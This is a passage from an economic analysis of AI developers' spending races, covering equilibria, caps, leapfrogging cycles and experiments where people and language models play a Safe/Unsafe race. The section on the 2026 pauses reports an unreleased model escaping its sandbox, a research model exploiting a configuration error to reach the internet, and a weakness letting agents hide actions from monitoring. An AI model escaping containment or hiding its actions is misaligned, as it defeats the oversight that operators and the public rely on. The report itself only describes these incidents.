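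The ratings also offer some evidence on allocation. In the Blotto game, developers keep changing which benchmarks they favour so that rivals can't predict them. Raman and colleagues followed 104 combinations of developer and category, and in 29 of them the developer stayed on the same side of its expected level in every quarter. If each quarter's result were a coin toss, we would expect fewer than one combination to do this over ten quarters. That comparison overstates the evidence against random allocation, because a developer's best model can stay the same from one quarter to the next. Even so, the lasting strengths look more like differences in what developers do well than random allocation. The catch-up pattern also seems to depend more on a developer's own weaknesses than on how strong its rivals are in a category.

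### Diminishing returns to compute

Returns to compute matter for stability because fast-diminishing returns can offset a steep contest. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, estimate how quickly they diminish from a scaling law for training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

*L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7*,

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase removes about 30% of whatever remains above that level.

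The paper compares a developer that spends $1,000 on training every year with one that starts at the same level and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. Under the paper's formula, the gap in loss grows for about 3.3 years and then shrinks. After ten years, the larger developer spends more than 300,000 times as much as the smaller one, but its lead is less than half its peak size. With an older estimate of the scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years.

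The evidence Gundlach and colleagues had in 2025 supports only part of this. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best came much closer to the best model at any price. When they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the results were inconclusive, and the gap between small models and the best ones seemed constant or even growing. The scaling law describes learning to predict a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves.

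Treating a lower loss as higher capability lets us combine this law with Raman and colleagues' condition for a pure-strategy equilibrium. The condition then fails only if doubling a developer's compute multiplies its odds of winning a comparison by more than about 2.1. That is a gain of about 130 points on the LM Arena scale, enough to move a model across most of the 150-point band that attracts 70% of the traffic. A single doubling seems unlikely to produce such a large gain, so a contest for votes may well be gradual enough to have a stable level of spending.

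This calculation has two weak points. The condition is hardest to meet at low spending, where each doubling reduces loss the most, so a developer might still do better by dropping out than by keeping up. The calculation also leaves out prizes other than votes. If a slightly better model speeds up a developer's own research, a small difference in loss could decide the race.

### The pauses of 2026

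OpenAI interrupted the training of its most advanced models twice between August and October 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to the company's account in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October.

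The executives' public calls for a slower pace and the White House Accord came in the same month. Neither visibly affected investment. At the end of October, the four large companies had barely changed their plans for 2026 and expected to spend more in 2027. Developers may still have heeded the calls, because a developer that slows its research can use new chips to serve customers.

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer will stop temporarily without being legally required to. They are weak evidence for the pacing equilibrium, because each pause followed one of OpenAI's own security failures, which it had reasons to fix whatever its rivals did. Even if a rival had slowed down in the same weeks, it might have done so because it was worried about its own models rather than in response to OpenAI.

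The pauses also put developers at little disadvantage. Suppose three equally advanced developers compete under Gan's rule, with his contest steepness of 0.075 per month, and one of them loses 11 days. Its chance of winning drops from 33.3% to 32.7%. A developer that intended to race would accept that drop for almost any worthwhile repair. The true steepness could be higher, but it would have to be much higher for an 11-day delay to matter much.

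Both of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria are consistent with a developer that pauses and then resumes. We could tell them apart by whether OpenAI returned to full speed after 1 October and whether a developer with a lead ever waited for a rival.

Rivals would need to see this too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. A rival that relied on the announcement would have believed for 22 days after training resumed that OpenAI was still paused. That delay is short compared with the months or years that mattered in *Racing to Ruin*, but a company that wanted to train in secret wouldn't announce a restart at all.

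Outside evaluators could shorten such delays, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. The Straits Times also reports on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research. The reviewers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, but had not verified OpenAI's fixes. Outsiders can therefore learn things about a developer that its rivals can't see. But this review concerned security, and an evaluator that helps to sustain pacing would also have to report how much compute the developer uses for training.

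### A race between Safe and Unsafe

Company decisions are hard to interpret because nobody knows the true payoffs, but in an experiment the researchers choose them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a type of race that Han and colleagues had modelled in 2020 into a game for pairs of people.

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player also earns 1 unit of money if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards has a 20% chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. The player furthest ahead at the end wins 100 units, and tied players split them.

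The winner, or each player in a tie, risks a setback that would erase everything it earned in the game. The probability of a setback is a maximum, *p*, times the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. A player that finishes behind keeps its earnings from the rounds and faces no risk.

The table gives a player's expected earnings at the three maximum risks in the experiment when each of the two players repeats one choice throughout.

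| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Both playing Safe is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − *p*), which requires a maximum risk of at least 51.5%. Both playing Unsafe is an equilibrium if 68(1 − *p*) is at least 5.4, which holds up to a maximum risk of 92.1%. Only Unsafe is an equilibrium below 51.5%, and only Safe is above 92.1%. Between those levels both are equilibria, as in the race between pacing and racing developers, and a player's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player should play Safe if it thinks its rival is at least 68% likely to do so. At 90%, it should play Safe if it thinks its rival is at least 3% likely to do so.

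Fernández Domingos and Han also let players respond to each other by adding two strategies that copy the rival's last choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these strategies available, two players who always choose Safe are no longer in equilibrium at any of the three risks. Against a player who always chooses Safe, one who copies but starts with Unsafe gets half a step ahead in the first round, plays Safe from then on and wins with little risk. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, this player earns about 97 units instead of 59.

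With all four strategies, Unsafe play is the only equilibrium outcome at 10% and 60%. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other. A player who does this against a rival that always chooses Unsafe stays half a step behind and keeps its earnings while the rival takes the risk. Under the same rules, the 90% race has two equilibria when players can choose from two strategies, but only one when they can choose from four.

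### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 of them completed the experiment. The 100-unit prize was worth £2. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%.

The researchers had planned in advance to compare only the 60% and 90% versions, and they found no significant difference between them. They added the 10% version later. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

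These results are far from equilibrium. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. With its standard settings, the model predicts almost entirely Unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost entirely Safe play at 90%. To fit the participants' behaviour, they had to make earnings have very little effect on which strategies players copy. In the fitted version, a player copies a strategy that earns 50 units more with a probability of 62%, compared with 50% if earnings had no effect.

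Participants responded to each other's choices. In a statistical model that included both players' last choices and their positions, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This result favours models in which developers react to each other over models in which each chooses once. If developers behave in the same way, a race that begins cautiously could stay more cautious than one that begins with unsafe choices, even if the payoffs are identical.

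The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is less consistent. When both players had just chosen Safe, participants who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant only in a version of the analysis that also accounted for their first choice. After choosing Unsafe themselves, participants who were ahead chose it again slightly more often. The simplest version that includes position also links being ahead to slightly more Unsafe choices, contrary to the title's claim.

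All these findings about responses and positions came from exploratory analysis, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating them as causes. Each pair played a single short race, so participants couldn't learn from one race to the next, as a developer might over several generations of models. The setback hurt only the player that took the risk. In most of the AI races described earlier, a disaster hurts everyone, so a player can't avoid it by coming second.

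### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. They compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with 340 records from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models.

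Players with similar averages could still play differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns and found human records in all of them. GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human one, but more than half of its records fitted none of the patterns. Claude Opus 5 used only two patterns, both of which began with Safe choices by both players. The rival's last choice best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on how far ahead or behind it was.

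A model can also choose a valid move without following the game. Pham and colleagues separately tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the players' positions correctly only 22% of the time and got 17% of the expected payoffs right. Its choices also changed with the story in the prompt, even when the payoffs were the same. It never chose Unsafe at any level of risk when the story was a technology race, but did so up to about 33% of the time with other stories.

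In races with three to five players, the response to falling behind also depended on the prompt. When the prompt didn't describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was in front and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described an executive who liked risk, the model chose Unsafe more often in front (63%) than in last place (50%). The payoffs were the same in both cases, so an equilibrium calculated from them couldn't have predicted this reversal. Researchers who use language models to simulate competing developers would have to test several wordings before attributing a result to the race itself.

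## What a missing equilibrium would mean for forecasts

The people and language models in those experiments mostly strayed from equilibrium play, even though their race had an equilibrium. That matters for forecasts that depend on developers reaching an equilibrium, but not for those that depend only on a trend continuing or an expert judging well. Without an equilibrium, a forecaster can often still estimate roughly how much developers will spend, but has much more trouble predicting how they will respond to a new rule.

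### Forecasts with and without an equilibrium

Gan's comparison of an 18-month race with a 69-month takeoff under a common rule is a what-if estimate from a solved model. It requires an equilibrium, meaning a research share that no racing developer wants to depart from. A missing equilibrium would directly undermine this kind of forecast, because Gan would have no race outcome to compare with the common rule.

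Trend extrapolation doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't involve checking whether a company would gain by changing its plan. Another year of 84% growth would take capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta from about $210 billion a quarter to about $390 billion. Expert judgement, whether from one person or combined across a panel, doesn't involve that check either, and it can give a different answer from the same data. Fitzgerald's estimate of a trillion dollars for 2027 averages only $250 billion a quarter.

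Extrapolation can fail even when a race has an equilibrium. In Gan's 18-month race, developers take about 15 months to get halfway but only about 3 more to finish, because better models speed up research. Someone who extended a straight line from the first 15 months would expect the second half to take another 15.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead forecasts investment using a single planner, who chooses investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. The model simulates economic growth, spending on AI and the division of compute between training and inference. Epoch AI used a single planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. The planner has no rivals, so the model doesn't need a Nash equilibrium.

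The planner's path may still be a poor forecast of a race. In the all-pay contest for a prize worth 10, two developers without a cap spend a total of 10 on average. A planner who didn't care which of them won would spend almost nothing on the contest. GATE has an option to model investors who spend too little on research because others share the benefits, but Epoch AI leaves other market structures to later work.

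### What a forecaster can predict in each case

When a race has one stable pure equilibrium, a forecaster can make point predictions of how much developers will invest and how a tax would change that amount. In the leaderboard contest with gradual rewards, for example, each developer invests 1.5 units in equilibrium when a unit costs 0.1. A tax that raises the unit cost to 0.125 lowers equilibrium investment to 1 unit.

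Forecasters can use a mixed equilibrium to predict a distribution of spending. In the all-pay contest with a cap of 7, average spending is 5, but each developer spends 7 more than half the time and never spends an amount between 4 and 7. If a forecaster has to give one number, 5 minimises the average squared error and 7 the average absolute error, but publishing the whole distribution is better.

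When there are several equilibria, a forecaster can describe a scenario for each one or look for limits that hold in all of them. The floor and ceiling that Fudenberg and Koh derive in *Racing to Ruin* are limits of this kind, and their argument for the ceiling also works with more than two developers.

The floor and ceiling coincide whenever a rival's capability doesn't affect the percentage by which a developer's own progress raises its profits, as in the earlier example with no contest for market share. The forecaster can then predict how far the technology goes without knowing which equilibrium the developers are in.

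If no exact equilibrium exists, an approximate one may be good enough for forecasting. In the all-pay contest with unequal budgets, an approximate equilibrium gives almost the same average spending as the exact equilibrium that exists under a different tie rule. The largest-integer game has no useful approximate equilibrium, so a forecaster would need a model of how players adjust. A forecaster would also need such a model if an equilibrium exists but developers don't find it.

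### Leapfrogging up to a cap

Suppose developers A and B compete every month for a contract worth 10. The higher spender wins, a tie splits the contract, and neither can spend more than 7. They take turns changing their monthly spending, in whole units, and each chooses the best response to its rival's current spending.

| Month | A's spending | B's spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
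| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In month 8, B can't go above 7. B would lose 2 on average by matching A, so it drops out. A then needs only 1 unit to win, and spending starts to climb again. Their combined spending averages 7 a month over the eight-month cycle, compared with 10 in the mixed equilibrium.

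The exact pattern depends on developers looking no further than the current month. In month 6, B earns 4 by spending 6 but loses 6 in month 7, when A overtakes it. If B spent 7 in month 6 instead, it would earn 3 that month, A would drop out, and B would earn another 3 in month 7. A has a similar reason to jump in month 5. Developers who looked ahead would therefore skip some of the intermediate spending levels, so a forecaster shouldn't expect a regular eight-month cycle.

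### Why adjustment can miss an equilibrium

Economists have studied this problem in simpler games, such as one that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each choose between two research directions. A wants to differ from B, B from C, and C from A. In the only equilibrium, each developer chooses by tossing a fair coin.

Suppose instead that the developers take turns responding. A and B start on the first direction and C on the second. Only A is dissatisfied, so it switches to the second. C now matches A, so it switches to the first, which leads B to switch to the second. After six switches they are back where they started. Exactly one developer is dissatisfied at each stage, so each gets what it wants two thirds of the time, compared with half the time in the coin-toss equilibrium. They also never all choose the same direction, which would happen a quarter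 of the time in that equilibrium.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, prove that a cycle is stable if no player can gain by a change of strategy that leads out of it. The result holds under two standard models of learning. In one, players move towards their best responses, and in the other, they gradually make more use of strategies that do better than average. Biggar and Papadimitriou also give a fast algorithm for checking whether a particular cycle is stable.

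If a cycle passes this test, a forecaster can predict the cycle itself. The leapfrogging cycle doesn't meet the simpler condition about switches, because a developer that is behind can often gain by jumping further than it does in the cycle.

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) used Jordan's game to prove more generally that no smooth uncoupled adjustment rule can guarantee that play converges to an equilibrium, even if every game under consideration has only one. A rule is uncoupled if each player responds to everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not to its rivals' payoffs. This fits AI developers fairly well, because they can see some of what their rivals do but rarely know how much those rivals gain from it.

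Jordan's game shows why. Suppose B and C choose evenly, but A chooses the first direction 52% of the time. This would be the equilibrium if C's payoffs were slightly different, and A's rule would then have to leave A at 52%. Because the rule can't depend on C's payoffs, it has to do the same in the original game. The same argument applies to B and C. Since nobody corrects their own departure from the equilibrium, some small departures grow.

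Uncoupled players can still reach an equilibrium in some games. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules always converge in special kinds of game, such as two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, they find that players can reach a pure equilibrium, if there is one, by experimenting at random and remembering the last two periods. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) finds that with enough players, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in nearly all games that have one. But only a few developers compete at the frontier of AI, and the contest with a cap of 7 has no pure equilibrium.

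Knowing rivals' payoffs wouldn't solve every forecasting problem either. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) studies continuous rules in which the next move depends only on current strategies, with no randomness or memory. It shows that in some games, no such rule can both draw play towards the equilibria from every starting point and prevent cycling even when play is nudged slightly along the way.

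Milionis and colleagues use a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. Because the loop has a hole and the space of all strategies does not, no continuous rule can move every point in that space onto the loop and keep it there. The researchers also prove a version of this result for approximate equilibria, with ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. That version still holds if the payoffs in the example change slightly.

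Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the exact version depends on a numerical coincidence that almost no game has. In two-player games without such coincidences, players can always converge by choosing one equilibrium and moving directly toward it. But they would have to find it first, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every large game, even with two players. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule with easily computed steps can guarantee convergence in every game, unless computing equilibria is easier than most experts believe.

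These results matter more for the claim that real developers will find an equilibrium by trial and error than for the small models in this report, which a forecaster can solve with algebra or a short program. A developer chooses among many combinations of chips, research projects and prices while its rivals change theirs. Its market may be an easy case, but the theorems give no general reason to expect that.

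### What stays predictable in a cycle

Average behaviour can be steady even when individual choices keep cycling. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) gives an example based on rock-paper-scissors. In its equilibrium, players use the three moves 28%, 31% and 41% of the time. Players who learn from experience leave this equilibrium and settle into a cycle, in which they use the moves 29%, 34% and 37% of the time on average.

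The average settles only if players give more weight to recent experience. If they weight all their experience equally, each change of direction takes longer than the last, and the average keeps moving. AI developers have good reason to give more weight to recent events, because chips and models change quickly.

Benaïm and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Jamie Brown Kruse and others in which sellers with limited capacity competed in a market with no pure equilibrium. Prices cycled, but their distribution over a whole session was close to the mixed equilibrium. Inference with limited serving capacity is the same type of market. If AI providers behave like the sellers in the experiment, the mixed equilibrium could be a good forecast of the range of prices over a year but a bad forecast of next week's price.

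Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, let six sellers change their prices at any time. In theory, the equilibrium was stable in one version of the market and unstable in the other. Prices cycled in both versions, but the cycles were larger in the unstable one. Overall, prices were close to the equilibrium distribution in the stable version and above it in the unstable version. Results were roughly similar for business professionals and students.

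These experiments are better evidence about prices than about data centres, because a seller can reverse a price change in seconds. Averages aren't always close to the equilibrium, as the leapfrogging example shows. In that example, a forecaster could still give a range of 0 to 7 for each developer and expect small increases followed by a large cut. The timing would be harder to predict. Cason and colleagues note that Edgeworth thought the order of the phases in his price cycles was predictable but their length was not.

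Total spending can be steadier than each developer's spending, depending on how the developers' choices are related. In the mixed equilibrium with a cap of 7, the standard deviation of one developer's spending is 51% of its average. For the two developers' total, it is 36%, because one often spends little when the other spends a lot. In the leapfrogging cycle, both developers raise their spending together, and the standard deviation of the total is 53% of its average.

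Forecasters can also predict total compute exactly and still be wrong about how it is divided. In the three-benchmark game, each developer always uses all 6 units but randomises how many go to each benchmark, so a forecast of the amount going to coding would usually be wrong.

### Predicting the effect of a policy

Past averages are usually an unreliable guide to what a policy will do, because the policy may change how developers behave. The table compares two predictions for the contract worth 10 under different common caps. One assumes developers play the equilibrium, mixed or pure, with finely divisible spending, and the other assumes they take turns as in the example.

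| Common cap | Average total in equilibrium | Average total when taking turns | Range when taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | Always 8, once they settle |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 1 to 11 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 | 1 to 13 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 1 to 17 |

If a regulator lowers the cap from 7 to 4, total spending falls from 10 to 8 in the equilibrium model but rises from 7 to 8 in the model where developers take turns. Spending under the new cap is the same in both models, so the opposite effects come entirely from what developers were doing under the old cap.

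How fast a losing developer can cut its spending also matters. Suppose B has long leases and must keep spending 6 for four more months before it can drop out. Average spending is then 9 with a cap of 7, and lowering the cap to 4 reduces it. A forecaster would need to know about the leases as well as the prize and the cap.

Some policy effects are easier to predict. Suppose the cap stays at 7 and a subsidy halves the cost of compute to 0.5 per unit. Matching a rival at 7 now earns 1.5 on average, so both developers stay at the cap and use 14 units in total. Before the subsidy, total use averaged 10 units in equilibrium and 7 when the developers took turns, so both models predict an increase, of 4 units in the first case and 7 in the second.

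A pause could mislead an observer even if it had no lasting effect. Suppose a regulator freezes both developers' spending in month 7 of the leapfrogging example, when the total is 13, and lifts the freeze three months later. Total spending then falls to 7 and then to 1. It would have fallen anyway, but someone comparing spending before and after the pause might credit the regulator. To avoid this mistake, an evaluator would need to know where in the cycle the pause began, or compare the developers with similar ones that didn't pause.

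Forecasting is also difficult when a model has several equilibria, because the model doesn't determine which one developers will reach. A temporary pause, like a public promise, can change what developers expect of each other without changing their later payoffs. Whether they then race or pace themselves depends on those expectations, so a forecaster has to estimate the pause's effect on them from other evidence, such as what the developers say or how they responded to earlier pauses.

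### When a cap makes spending predictable

A common cap makes spending predictable if it is low enough that each developer would rather match its rival at the cap than drop out. For the contract worth 10, the limit is half the prize, or 5. With a cap of 4, the leapfrogging stops after a few moves:

- A spends 1, B spends 2, and A spends 3.
- B goes to the cap of 4, where A can no longer overtake it.
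- A matches B, because half the contract is worth 5 and A pays only 4.

Both developers then stay at 4. With a cap of 6, both would lose 1 on average if they matched each other at the cap, so one drops out and the cycle continues. A cap between half the prize and the full prize therefore changes behaviour without making it predictable. A cap above the full prize has no effect, since neither developer wants to spend that much.

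A more gradual contest may not need a cap. The leaderboard contest in which each developer invests 1.5 already has a stable equilibrium. A cap of 2 would change nothing there, and a cap of 1 would lead both developers to invest 1, but spending is predictable in either case.

The regulator's main difficulty is that nobody can measure the prize well. A cap of 7 is loose if the contract is worth 10 and tight if it is worth 20. If the market is growing, a cap that leaves spending unstable this year could stabilise it later. If investors lose confidence and developers come to expect a smaller prize, a cap that now stabilises spending could stop doing so.

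As in the earlier contests, a common cap works less well if developers' maximum capabilities differ, unless the contest is fairly gradual. If A can spend 5 and B only 4, B can't match A's final move. B drops out, A cuts its spending, and total spending cycles between 1 and 9, with an average of 5. With equal caps of 4, the total would be 8.

Even a well-chosen cap makes only the capped quantity predictable. Developers can still compete through algorithms, hiring or how they divide their compute. A forecaster could know exactly how many chips each developer uses without knowing which will have the best coding model.

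### Signs that would distinguish the cases

Several patterns in spending would help a forecaster decide which model to use, although each has other possible explanations.

| Observation | Case it supports | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer spends up to the same limit | A tight cap with one stable outcome | A temporary chip shortage |
| Most spend the limit, some spend far less, and almost nobody is just below it | A mixed equilibrium with a looser cap | Developers that serve different markets |
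| Several small increases, then a large cut by one developer | A leapfrogging cycle | Bad news about that developer's products |
| Frequent reversals in no regular order | A mixed equilibrium | Private news about costs or research |
| Steady spending or shares that return after a shock | One stable equilibrium | Contracts that prevent quick changes |
| Long steady periods with sudden joint changes | Several equilibria | A new technology or rule that changes payoffs |

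The size and order of spending changes can distinguish a cycle from a mixed equilibrium. If a developer draws its spending independently from the same distribution each month, increases and cuts are equally common and equally large on average. In the leapfrogging example, by contrast, A makes three increases of 2 units for every cut of 6. In a related method for markets with many prices, Cason and colleagues track the median and spread of prices together, and a cycle shows up as repeated movement around the same path.

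Such tests need a lot of data. Cason and colleagues report that earlier experiments with 30 trading periods typically captured only one or two complete cycles, while their continuous market produced hundreds per session. Large companies revise their capital spending plans only a few times a year, so detecting a cycle in those plans could take decades. Prices, usage limits and short-term chip rentals change more often, so tests using them would take less time.

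The small changes in spending plans after July 2026 look most like steady spending, but long contracts could produce the same pattern in a race with no stable level. Developers' choices will be most informative when they are free to change course. If a developer's large lease ends and it renews at about the same size while its rivals expand, that would be evidence for a stable equilibrium. If it leaps ahead of them or gives up the capacity, a leapfrogging model would fit better.
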